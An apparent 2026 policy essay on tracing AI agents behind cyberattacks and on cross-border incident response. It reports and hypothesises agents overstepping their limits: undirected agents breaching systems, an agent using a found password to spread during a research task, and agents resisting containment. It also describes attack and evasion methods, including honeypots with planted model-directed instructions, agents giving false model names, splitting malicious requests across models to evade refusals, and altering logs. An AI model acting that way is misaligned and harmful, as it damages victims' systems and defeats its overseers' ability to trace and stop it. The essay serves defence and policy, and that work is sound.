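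Attackers can forge many of the clues used to identify them. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a fragment that made it look North Korean. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the fragment didn't match the rest of the program, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Agents make several of these clues less reliable. An agent can write new code for every attack, so investigators have less to compare. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite a malicious program called PROMPTFLUX that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. Agents can also work all night, although the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign still worked office hours.

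Agents can also imitate the habits of known groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on MITRE's descriptions of five Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups, then had it attack simulated networks defended by another AI agent. Claude broke into a company network in all ten attempts but failed in all ten against a military one. In the successful runs, 55 to 80% of the techniques it used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating.

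Balassone and colleagues conclude that agents fundamentally undermine attribution by technique, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Hacking groups share many techniques, so a run could also match a group that the agent wasn't imitating. A convincing impostor would also have to copy the group's servers, custom code and choice of victims. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security agents or simulated networks.

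In eight of the ten successful runs, the agent took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control the computers it had captured. This habit wasn't in any of the profiles and probably came from the model or its tools. Investigators can look for habits like this one.

### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that recorded how visitors connected to it and how they clicked, typed and moved the mouse. In a small test under controlled conditions, a simple classifier used these records to distinguish six web agents from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers without error. After only three requests, however, its F1 score (which counts both missed and mistaken identifications, with 100% being perfect) was just over 60%.

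Encrypting the traffic doesn't hide all of these patterns. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang et al., 2025) identified 50 agents without reading their messages, with about 87% accuracy when the researchers had already studied every agent in the test.

Recognising an agent doesn't reveal whether it is hostile, since companies now use agents for ordinary work. A decoy system, or honeypot, avoids this problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that the research group Palisade built to detect AI hackers. It poses as a poorly protected server and displays text containing instructions that a language model might obey but a person or an ordinary program would not. The researchers also measure how fast the visitor replies, because agents answer faster than people.

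By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the decoy had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. The researchers found 14 possible agents among them and confirmed three with both tests. These figures predate ARTEX, so they probably understate the problem now. Using two tests helps to rule out false alarms. If a single test wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary attempts, it would produce about 2,100 false alarms alongside the 14 possible agents.

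A decoy detects only the agents that visit it. OpenAI's agents specifically targeted Hugging Face, so a decoy elsewhere on the internet would have missed them. A decoy inside Hugging Face's network might have raised the alarm earlier.

### Identifying the model

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, all using the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The researchers identified individual models from their clicks, scrolling and timing with F1 scores of up to 96%. When they changed the harness, scores fell almost to chance, though training on examples from both harnesses brought the average back to between 74 and 81%. The method was also poor at detecting models it had not seen before, and it was tested only on agents browsing the web.

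In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used decoys to identify the models behind attacking agents. The decoys offer something an intruder wants, such as access keys for electrical substations, but the agent has to fill in forms to get it. One form asks which model is making the request, as if the connection required this. Others ask for a work log or a risk assessment in plain prose, because models differ in how they write. The two decoys that combined the agent's answer about its model with its writing style identified the correct model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs.

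Most of that success came from agents naming their own model. When the researchers used only the agents' writing and other behaviour, they were right in 36 to 54% of runs. That is far better than the 7% expected from guessing, but not accurate enough to justify accusing anyone.

An operator can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini's team did this with six models, the accuracy of the combined method fell to 8%. A classifier using behaviour alone still identified 77%, but it had already seen the same models, harnesses and task. The team suggests believing a declared name only if they hold writing samples from that model, and this rule raised the combined method's accuracy to 79%. But every false name in the test belonged to a model outside the group they were studying, so an operator who chose a name from inside the group could still defeat the rule.

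Agents also give false names without being told to. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same discontinued version of Claude, possibly because its name is common in their training data. An investigator who found that name in a server log and attributed the agent to Anthropic would very likely be wrong.

The harness is harder to disguise by lying, because it can be identified without relying on the agent's answers. One decoy leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records what happens, since each harness has its own time limit for waiting. Using this and similar methods, Pasquini and colleagues identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of runs.

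Even correctly identifying the model may not narrow the search much, because thousands of people can use the same one. For example, ARTEX users' preference for Chinese models reveals almost nothing about their nationality. A model that matched nothing on the market would be a much better clue. OpenAI had never released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so an investigator who recognized this would have suspected either a developer's test or a theft.

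### From the model to the account

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that an agent identify itself by presenting a signed digital token to each service it contacts. The token would contain a permanent number, the name of the responsible organisation and a list of what the agent may do. A registry would confirm that the token was valid. In their example, a hospital's agent submits insurance claims and then starts asking for a patient's old records. The insurer sees that the token doesn't cover such requests, blocks the agent and contacts the hospital, which discovers that someone has hijacked the agent.

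Identifiers are most useful for undirected action, because an honest operator has no reason to remove them. If OpenAI's agent had presented one to the Medicare portal in June, Services Australia's logs would have contained the name of the company to call. Criminals who run agents on their own computers will leave identifiers off, and others will steal them or keep changing them. Agents that work through an ordinary web browser may have no way to present one.

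A missing token could become a warning sign, but only after a large share of legitimate agents carry one. Several incompatible standards are now competing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start adoption with hospitals and banks, which already have regulators and could refuse to deal with unidentified agents.

Customer checks would connect the account to a real person. AI companies and cloud providers could verify their customers' identities, as banks must, before selling access to their most capable models. A check at sign-up does little about stolen accounts, which ARTEX users were already collecting, so companies would also need to check again when an account suddenly started behaving differently.

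An AI company's records often already link an agent to an account, but nobody knows where to look, because the victim sees only the attack and the company may not know it happened. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) suggests planting a marker that will appear both where the agent is operating and in the company's records. An authorised body, such as the police, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks AI companies to search their records for those few minutes. A company that finds the marker can suspend the account and, after the proper legal steps, identify the customer.

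If the operator isn't trying to hide, a random reference code is enough. This would suit a case like the Medicare breach. Investigators may not have to plant the code, because any long string works if it was unique at the time and the agent passed it to the model. A server that puts a different number on every reply may therefore have supplied a marker by accident.

Hostile operators can rewrite the content an agent reads before that content reaches the AI company, which destroys a marker made from a simple code. Chocron and colleagues instead build the marker from a combination of ordinary features, such as a page's purpose, layout and style, that the agent must understand to do its work. In simulated hacking, they found 96% of marked sessions. They still found 71% when the operator knew every feature that might be used and rewrote the ones it found. In separate tests, this kind of rewriting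 cut the share of hacking challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

False matches are a bigger obstacle. The method wrongly matched 3.6% of unmarked hacking sessions. If the same rate applied to a company with 100,000 sessions in the relevant few minutes, it would produce about 3,600 false matches alongside the correct one. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but investigators should still treat a match as a reason to examine an account, not as proof.

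Operators can also divide an attack among several companies' models, so that no company sees all of it. The person who breached Mexican government agencies used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got malicious code 43% of the time when they split the work between two models, but only 3% when they used the models separately. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want companies to pool their observations in a new exchange.

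All of these methods need logs that nobody has altered. One common safeguard adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match, and a company that regularly gives the latest code to an outsider can't recalculate them all unnoticed. But this protects only entries already in the log. An agent with administrator control could stop the recording or write false entries, so companies should keep the log on a system that the agent can't reach.

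A stronger safeguard is attestation, in which a cloud provider or special hardware certifies what software is running. This is technically feasible in controlled cloud systems but much harder for a working agent, whose behaviour changes as it calls tools and starts other agents. Keeping records for longer would be simpler. OpenAI found the June breach of Medicare in a review it finished by August, and a company that deleted its records after 30 days might never have found it.

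### What remains when the model is open-weight

If an agent's operator downloads the model and runs it privately, the developer has no records to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method.

Operators who use an open-weight model through a hosting company may leave account records and logs there. Many customers use these companies, partly because the larger models need expensive hardware. Operators who host everything themselves still need internet connections and often rented servers, which investigators can trace in the usual ways. Decoys still work, because they don't require the developer's help. In a small trial on real attackers, Pasquini and colleagues' decoys identified one attacker running DeepSeek-V4.1, a model not included in their experiments.

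Attackers' mistakes also help investigators. The security company Palo Alto Networks learned which model and harness one attacker was using because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. According to Just Security, officials in Taiwan suspected that groups linked to China were behind an AI-assisted attack on government systems, and an Israeli company concluded that the agents had run on open-source harnesses. Anyone can download such a harness, so the suspicion about China must rest on other evidence.

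For some attacks, analysts may be able to identify only "an unknown operator using this model with this harness". That would still help defenders connect attacks that used the same unusual combination.

### Four explanations for one intrusion

Investigators rarely get proof, so they have to weigh explanations against one another. Suppose someone or something has broken into a government statistics website. An analyst considers a foreign state, a criminal group, an agent acting without orders, and a false flag, meaning an attacker who wants another country to take the blame. The analyst then learns that the intruder read ordinary spending figures, left a small test file, and didn't try to hide its presence or keep its access.

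To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing this evidence if that explanation were true. For a foreign state, the product is 0.30 × 0.04, or 0.012. The analyst then divides this by the sum of the products for all four explanations, 0.058, to get a revised probability of 21%.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of this evidence if true | Revised probability | Revised probability without undirected action |
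|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | 30% | 4% | 21% | 67% |
| Criminal group | 50% | 1% | 9% | 28% |
| Undirected action | 10% | 40% | 69% | Not considered |
| False flag | 10% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

(Rounding makes the last two columns add up to slightly more than 100%.)

An analyst who left out undirected action would report that a foreign state was "likely" to be responsible, on both the American and the British scale. The evidence fits a state badly, but it fits a criminal or a false flag even worse. The analyst could have noticed the problem, because evidence like this had only a 2% chance of appearing under the three remaining explanations taken together. When the evidence is very unlikely under every explanation on a list, the list is probably incomplete.

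Many Australians made a similar mistake in 2016, when they suspected a foreign state after their first online census crashed within hours. Egan and Nie recount that, after months of work, investigators found that poor preparation had left the system open to an amateur attack.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the analyst had started undirected action at only 1% and raised the others in proportion, undirected action would end at about 17% and a foreign state at 55%. Better counts of past incidents would give analysts a firmer basis for the starting probabilities.

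Asking the large AI companies to search their records would help more than further argument. Suppose a search would find an undirected agent 80% of the time if one were responsible, and would be expected to find nothing under the other explanations. If the companies then found nothing, the probability of undirected action would fall from 69% to 31%, and the probability that a foreign state was responsible would rise to 46%. The analyst still couldn't name a culprit, but would have a good reason to investigate states more closely.

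### When an agent's act counts as a state's

Finding out who ran an agent doesn't settle whether a state is legally responsible for what the agent did. Lawyers usually start from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do, including its armed forces and intelligence services. It is responsible for what a private company does mainly when the company exercises governmental powers, acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or does something the state later adopts as its own.

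The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" narrowly. In 1986 it held that financing, training and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because that would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government doesn't become responsible for a company's agents by buying its models or regulating it. The United States was therefore almost certainly not responsible for the Medicare breach, though it would have been if an American agency had told OpenAI to get the data.

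The rule for a state's own organs is much stricter. The state is responsible for them even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Lawyers haven't settled how this applies to software that chooses its own steps, but it would be natural to treat an army's agent like the army's other equipment. If an American military agent hacked into a Chinese hospital without being ordered to, the United States would probably still be responsible. Whether the hack was unlawful would be a separate question, because some rules of international law require intent.

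*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a framework with separate findings on whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Commanders would be responsible if they failed to take reasonable measures against the kinds of unlawful acts they should have expected from the system. This test could cover acts that no one directed, because it doesn't require the commander to have wanted the result.

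Keeping the findings separate also guards against blaming the owner of a hijacked computer. The Tallinn Manual, an independent expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, warns that the fact that an attack came from a government's network is "usually insufficient evidence" that the government was responsible.

A duty of due diligence could apply even where a state had no part in the attack. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The duty wouldn't make the American government responsible for OpenAI's break-in. But once the government knew that an agent on American soil was attacking Australia, it would have to take reasonable steps to stop the attack. Australia wouldn't need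 to prove that anyone had intended the attack.

Governments disagree about whether such a duty binds them in cyberspace. France and Germany have said it does, while Britain said in 2021 that there wasn't yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule. Even where it applies, the duty depends on what a state knows and what happens on its territory. If a criminal downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on a server in a third country, that country would have to act once it found out, but it is much less clear that China would have to.

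### Money for attribution research

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Enhanced Attribution programme in 2016 to follow individual hackers across many campaigns and produce evidence that the government could share without exposing secret sources. That year, Georgia Tech announced a Defense Department contract of about $17 million for attribution research. A later DARPA programme, SMOKE, aimed to help security testers build attack infrastructure that imitates real hacking groups. Its findings could also help investigators recognise a false flag.

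It is hard to establish how much governments now spend on tracing agents. Intelligence agencies do much of the attribution work, and the United States and Britain publish only broad totals for those agencies' budgets, so outsiders couldn't tell a large secret programme from none. General public spending on cybersecurity isn't a good guide either. Britain's £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield is for detecting and blocking attacks, and the European Union's Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes support many kinds of security work.

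The proposals would spend new money in different ways. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund public research on decoys for agents. They also want investment in better attestation and in identifiers that protect privacy. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that CISA design a breach-tracking system that would help identify attackers, and that a new federally funded research centre take over the routine data collection.

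Egan and Nie want an AI Security Review Board with its own budget, full-time experts and the power to demand evidence, but they don't estimate its cost. They model it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated how Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023 and blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". That board had part-time members and no power to compel testimony, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. A new board would be too slow to help during a crisis, but months later it could establish whether the first attribution was correct. Analysts need that information to improve their starting probabilities.

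Decoys look like the best early investment. Small teams have already built working ones, and anyone can check a decoy's results by attacking it with a known model. But decoys would need regular funding, because they become less useful once attackers have read about them, and each new model needs fresh samples. Pasquini and colleagues want to run a large network of decoys on the open internet, which would show how the use of agents changes over time.

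### Whether politics matters more than technique

Governments often know more than they are willing to announce, so better attribution techniques may change less than researchers hope. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that "attribution is what states make of it", because its quality depends partly on how much effort a government thinks a case is worth. The attack on the 2018 Olympics fits their argument. American officials told reporters within weeks that Russia was responsible, but the United States didn't bring charges until October 2020. In the European Union, naming the state responsible remains a political decision for each member government.

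This is a good objection to the claim that research will lead to faster public accusations. It is less persuasive about threat assessments, because ministers need a private answer whether or not they intend to accuse anyone. It also mostly concerns attacks that somebody ordered. With an agent, investigators may first have to find out whether there was an order, and even a government that badly wants to know can't find out without the operator's records or good evidence from the victim's systems.

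Better techniques could also make some political excuses harder to believe. A state that had ordered an attack could now claim that one of its agents had acted alone, and after the summer of 2026 many people would find that plausible. The victim could ask for the agent's logs, under the safeguards described above, and a government telling the truth could use them to support its claim. Refusing to share them wouldn't prove that the government was lying, since armed forces have other reasons to keep their logs secret, but other states would have little reason to take its word.

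## Multinational response to incidents that unfold in minutes

An agent can cross several borders in an afternoon, but getting its logs from another government can take months. Officials in the affected countries need to know whom to call, what they may do before anyone understands the incident, and which decisions must wait for a minister. Governments already have many channels for reporting computer incidents to one another. They could use most of these to report an agent that nobody directed, but hardly any require prompt reports.

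### The channels that exist

The oldest channel is the network of computer emergency response teams, which grew out of an accident. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself so aggressively that it disabled thousands of machines. Many administrators disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from emails explaining how to stop the worm. Within weeks the Pentagon funded the first response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have a national team, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) links more than 700 teams.

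| Arrangement | Members | What triggers it | Deadline | Would an undirected agent trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response teams in FIRST | Teams from governments, companies and universities | Anything a team chooses to share | None | Yes |
| Budapest Convention contacts | About 80 states, without China or Russia | A criminal investigation that needs foreign help | Immediate help, with no set number of hours | Yes, at least until police learn that nobody intended it |
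| UN directory of contact points | More than 100 states | An urgent incident that a state chooses to raise | None | Yes, if a state chooses to use it |
| EU reporting rules and crisis plan | 27 states | A significant incident; the crisis plan covers those that overwhelm one state or seriously affect two | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller one | Yes, if the harm is large enough |
| Five Eyes | Five states | The agencies' own judgement | None published | Yes, if one of the agencies knows about it |
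| NATO | 32 states | A request for help or consultation, or an armed attack | None | Help and consultation, yes; collective defence, almost certainly not |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in 2024 | None, since it works on testing | None | No |
| US-China incident channel | Two states | A "serious" incident, not yet defined | None published | Probably |

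The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, requires each party to keep a contact on duty at all hours. It defines illegal access as an intentional act, so police might have to drop a case once they learned that an agent had acted on its own. They wouldn't know that in the first hours. During that time, one country could still use the contacts to ask another to make a company preserve its data for at least 60 days while the formal paperwork follows.

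The UN directory opened in May 2024 and lists diplomatic and technical contacts for each participating state. UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts answer. A state that receives a real message has no deadline for giving a substantive reply.

The European rules are the most demanding. A hospital or power company must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and say whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act. It can get help even if it doesn't suspect one. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) still see a gap in how Europe governs autonomous cyber operations, and want the EU to monitor agents in real time.

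Victims can report only what they notice, so developers' reporting duties matter more when no one directed the agent's action. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious security breaches within five. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes similar duties elsewhere. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York allows about 72 hours, and China also demands rapid reports. But these reports go to the regulator that made the rule. A company could meet all these deadlines without telling a foreign hospital that its agent had broken in, and OpenAI's late notice to Australia shows that companies can't be relied on to give such warnings voluntarily.

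Staff at the AI institutes would understand a misbehaving model better than almost anyone, but unlike the response teams, they have no duty to answer calls at night. A shared duty roster might be the cheapest improvement to the whole system. It would let a response team facing a strange intrusion ask someone who tests models whether it looks like the work of an agent.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

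On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that chip export controls stayed out of the talks, which removed an obvious source of deadlock. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system within the week. They also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

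*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments use different terms for what the channel covers. The White House wrote "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and Beijing wrote "AI incidents". The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same thing, but it would matter if an American official decided not to report an incident because it involved a cheap model running a hacking tool rather than a super intelligence.

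EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert. Bessent had spoken of a serious incident involving either government's models. That wording doesn't depend on intent, so an escaped test would count. It is less clear whether China would have to report a criminal in Brazil running a downloaded Chinese model, which Beijing might not know about.

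Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention the incident channel. If both armies kept to it, the agreement would help with military agents, but the agents that caused trouble in the summer belonged to companies.

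Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification and doesn't restrain either side's AI development. This standard seems right, because a phone line can't stop a country from building a dangerous agent but might keep an official from mistaking an accident for an attack.

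The older lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that calls on the Defense Telephone Link require 48 hours' notice. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the defence link during the balloon incident of 2023.

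### A timed example

The following case is an illustration with invented times and numbers. A company in state A gives an agent a long research task. The agent can't get some of the data by permitted means, so it uses a password it has found to enter the systems of a software supplier in state B. The supplier's maintenance tools connect to about 2,000 customers in states B and C. It is 2 am in all three states, and the number of systems the agent has entered doubles every half hour.

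| Time since break-in | Systems entered if nobody stops the agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The agent enters the supplier in B. |
| 1 hour | 4 | A hospital in B notices strange sign-ins, cancels the password on its own systems and isolates a server. |
| 1½ hours | 8 | The hospital calls B's national response team. |
| 2 hours | 16 | B's team sends technical details to C's team, which warns a port. |
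| 2½ hours | 32 | B's team traces the traffic to the company in A and calls its emergency number. |
| 2¾ hours | 45 | The company suspends the agent, if the person on duty has permission. |
| 5½ hours | About 2,000 | The agent has reached every customer. |
| 7 hours | About 2,000 | The company's office opens. |
| 24 hours | About 2,000 | An early warning falls due under EU rules. |
| 48 hours | About 2,000 | A call on the US-China defence link becomes possible, if someone requested it at the start. |
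| 72 hours | About 2,000 | The fuller EU notification falls due. |

The agent enters about 45 systems if the duty engineer may act, and all of them if the engineer has to wait for a manager at nine o'clock. Finding the company an hour sooner would cut the 45 to about 11. Shortening the legal deadline from 72 hours to 24 would save no systems, though investigators would get better evidence.

This response is quick by recent standards. B's team traces the source in an hour, whereas OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The spread could also be much faster. In January 2003 the Slammer worm initially doubled roughly every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Phone calls would be too slow to stop an agent that fast, and only defences already running on the victims' own systems would help.

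Stopping the source also doesn't repair the damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes without asking any government, but airlines and hospitals spent days restarting machines by hand. States B and C would likewise need help with recovery after the agent had stopped, so the notice from A should list what the agent changed as well as where it went.

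### Which steps to approve in advance

The steps in the example differ in who can take them and how much harm a mistake would do. The FBI already recommends automating the simplest ones inside a single organisation. Across borders, it would help to add an agreement that a company in one country will act on a call from a response team in another.

| Step | Who acts | Approve in advance? |
|---|---|---|
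| Cancel stolen passwords and access keys | The organisation that issued them | Yes, automatically |
| Isolate an affected computer | Its owner | Yes for most; a duty manager decides for patient records or port cranes |
| Suspend one agent or customer account | The developer or cloud company in A | Yes, when a recognised response team asks, with a review within a day |
| Preserve logs | The developer or cloud company in A | Yes |
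| Send a factual notice to B and C | A's national contact | Yes |
| Suspend a whole model | The developer's leaders or A's government | Seldom, because other users may depend on it |
| Block all internet traffic from A | The governments of B and C | No, this needs a political decision |
| Disable computers in A, or accuse A | The governments of B and C | No, this needs a political decision |

Suppose a fraction *p* of requests concern real incidents and the rest are mistakes. Acting at once avoids a loss of *g* in a real incident and causes a loss of *c* when the request is a mistake. Approval in advance is worthwhile if *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, that is, if *p* is above *c*/(*g* + *c*).

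If suspending one account costs $10,000 in lost work and avoids $1 million of damage, *p* only has to be above 1%, so the company should act even if it expects nearly every request to be a false alarm. If blocking all traffic from a country costs $100 million and avoids $10 million of damage, *p* has to be above 91%, and nobody can be that sure two hours into an incident. These figures are also invented, but no plausible figures would put the two steps in the same category.

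Suspending a whole model is an awkward in-between case. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June as evidence that one government can abruptly change who has access to such models. A hospital in C might be relying on the same model as the misbehaving agent to sort emergency calls, so the company should suspend the single agent first and switch off the model only if other copies are also misbehaving.

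State A could give the arrangement legal force without letting foreign officials command its companies. A's own law would require a developer to suspend an agent within, say, 15 minutes of a verified request from State B. The suspension would end after 24 hours unless A's authorities renewed it. A would want the same commitment from B, since the next incident might involve an agent from B.

There is a good precedent for respecting borders in this way. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned server that had once controlled a version of PlugX, a spying program that was still spreading by itself through USB sticks. Sekoia could have sent every infected computer a command to delete the program, but it let each country's authorities decide for machines on their own territory. By the end of 2024 about ten countries had gone ahead. This process protected sovereignty but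 took more than a year, so it would work well for cleaning up after an agent but would be far too slow to stop one.

Suspending an agent through its developer stops it only if it still depends on the developer. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar argue that military cyber agents could copy themselves and embed in many places at once, resisting containment in a way that no physical weapon can. Their proposals include defensive AI and backups that work without computers. In the timed example, an agent that had moved to an open-weight model on the supplier's servers would keep running after A's company suspended it. The call to A would still help, because B could learn from the company's logs where the agent had gone.

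### What the nuclear precedents achieved

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive dust on their shoes and at first suspected their own reactor. The Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. In response, diplomats completed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in only five months.

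The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies to accidents that have released or may release radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must tell the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, the place and what it knows about the release. It must also keep a contact available around the clock. The duty to notify doesn't depend on intent or fault, so it would suit incidents caused by AI agents that no one directed. The United States and China have both accepted this duty for reactors.

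The convention gave governments a common form of notice, a central body to pass it on and regular joint exercises, but it didn't make them all report honestly. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked its members about it, and none reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied that the site was responsible.

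Sweden detected Chernobyl, and European countries detected the ruthenium release, because anyone with the right instruments can pick up radiation. AI agents emit no comparable signal, and victims may not notice one for months. An AI version of the 1986 convention would therefore depend more on developers' honesty than the original depends on that of reactor owners. Decoys that attract and identify agents are the closest equivalent to Sweden's detectors, which is another reason to fund them.

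The other, less famous precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, one in each capital. The centers opened the next year. Their staff work around the clock and send written messages in agreed formats. Most messages are routine, such as notices of missile tests and weapons movements. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START arms treaty alone. When Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches.

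Routine traffic is an advantage because people who exchange messages every day know that the line works and what a normal message looks like, whereas a hotline used once in ten years may go unanswered. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for computer incidents too, and the Obama administration reportedly did so in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The warning got through, but it is much harder to say whether it changed anything.

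A message also has to reach the people who would otherwise misread the event. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on before the crews saw that the rocket was heading out to sea. In the timed example, a notice from A to B's foreign ministry would be nearly useless if the hospital and B's cyber command didn't see it.

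### Proposals for a faster response

Much of the research on AI emergencies starts from the worst case. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) cover how to detect a loss of control, alert the right people and contain the system. They want governments to help protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and want both governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that for the second kind, governments must invest now in restricting what an AI system could attack, because they couldn't make up for failing to do so later.

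Notification between states matters mainly while someone can still regain control of the agent. This was possible in every case known so far, and a notification system that handled such cases well would be better prepared for a catastrophe than one first used during a catastrophe. RAND's advice on protecting model weights is especially relevant to the timed example, because a developer cannot control an agent running on stolen weights.

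In *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, an April essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Rosen and Kraprayoon (2026) regard autonomous cyber agents as a new category of threat that existing law was not designed for. According to *In Foreign Affairs*, a summary by IAPS, where both work, they want governments to build technical defences, restore the capacity of critical institutions and establish new international norms.

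One possible norm is that the United States and China leave each other's critical infrastructure alone. However, *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) describes how the Chinese military hackers known as Volt Typhoon are positioning themselves inside American power grids, water plants and transport systems. Beijing would have to withdraw them or be in violation as soon as it signed. Xi and President Obama agreed to an earlier limit on hacking in 2015, when they pledged not to use it to steal commercial secrets. Security companies saw a fall in such thefts for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

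A ban on attacks would also not cover agents that nobody ordered to attack. It would be more useful if each country also promised to warn the other when one of its agents reached a power grid or hospital, and to stop the agent at its source. That promise is easier to keep than the ban, because neither government gains if an accident caused by its agent looks like a deliberate attack.

The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports proposals from two experts in a long-running US-China dialogue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled attacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same phrase for different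 levels of autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

"Still under investigation" may be the most valuable of those messages. It is often the only honest one in the first hours, and it gives the other side a reason to wait. Karson and Koh would limit their channel to shared risks such as malfunctions, theft and loss of control, and exclude clearly hostile acts by states. That is sensible, but at first nobody may know which of these an intrusion is. The channel should accept any dangerous incident of unknown origin and move it elsewhere if it turns out to be an attack.

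Karson and Koh also disagree with Jiang about who should answer. They prefer civilian agencies, because China tends to cut military contacts when relations sour. The State Department would lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its Chinese counterpart would perhaps be the foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration. Their case is stronger for companies' agents, which have caused the known incidents, than for military ones. A military would still need its own line for its agents, and the memorandum that the two militaries agreed to sign could cover that.

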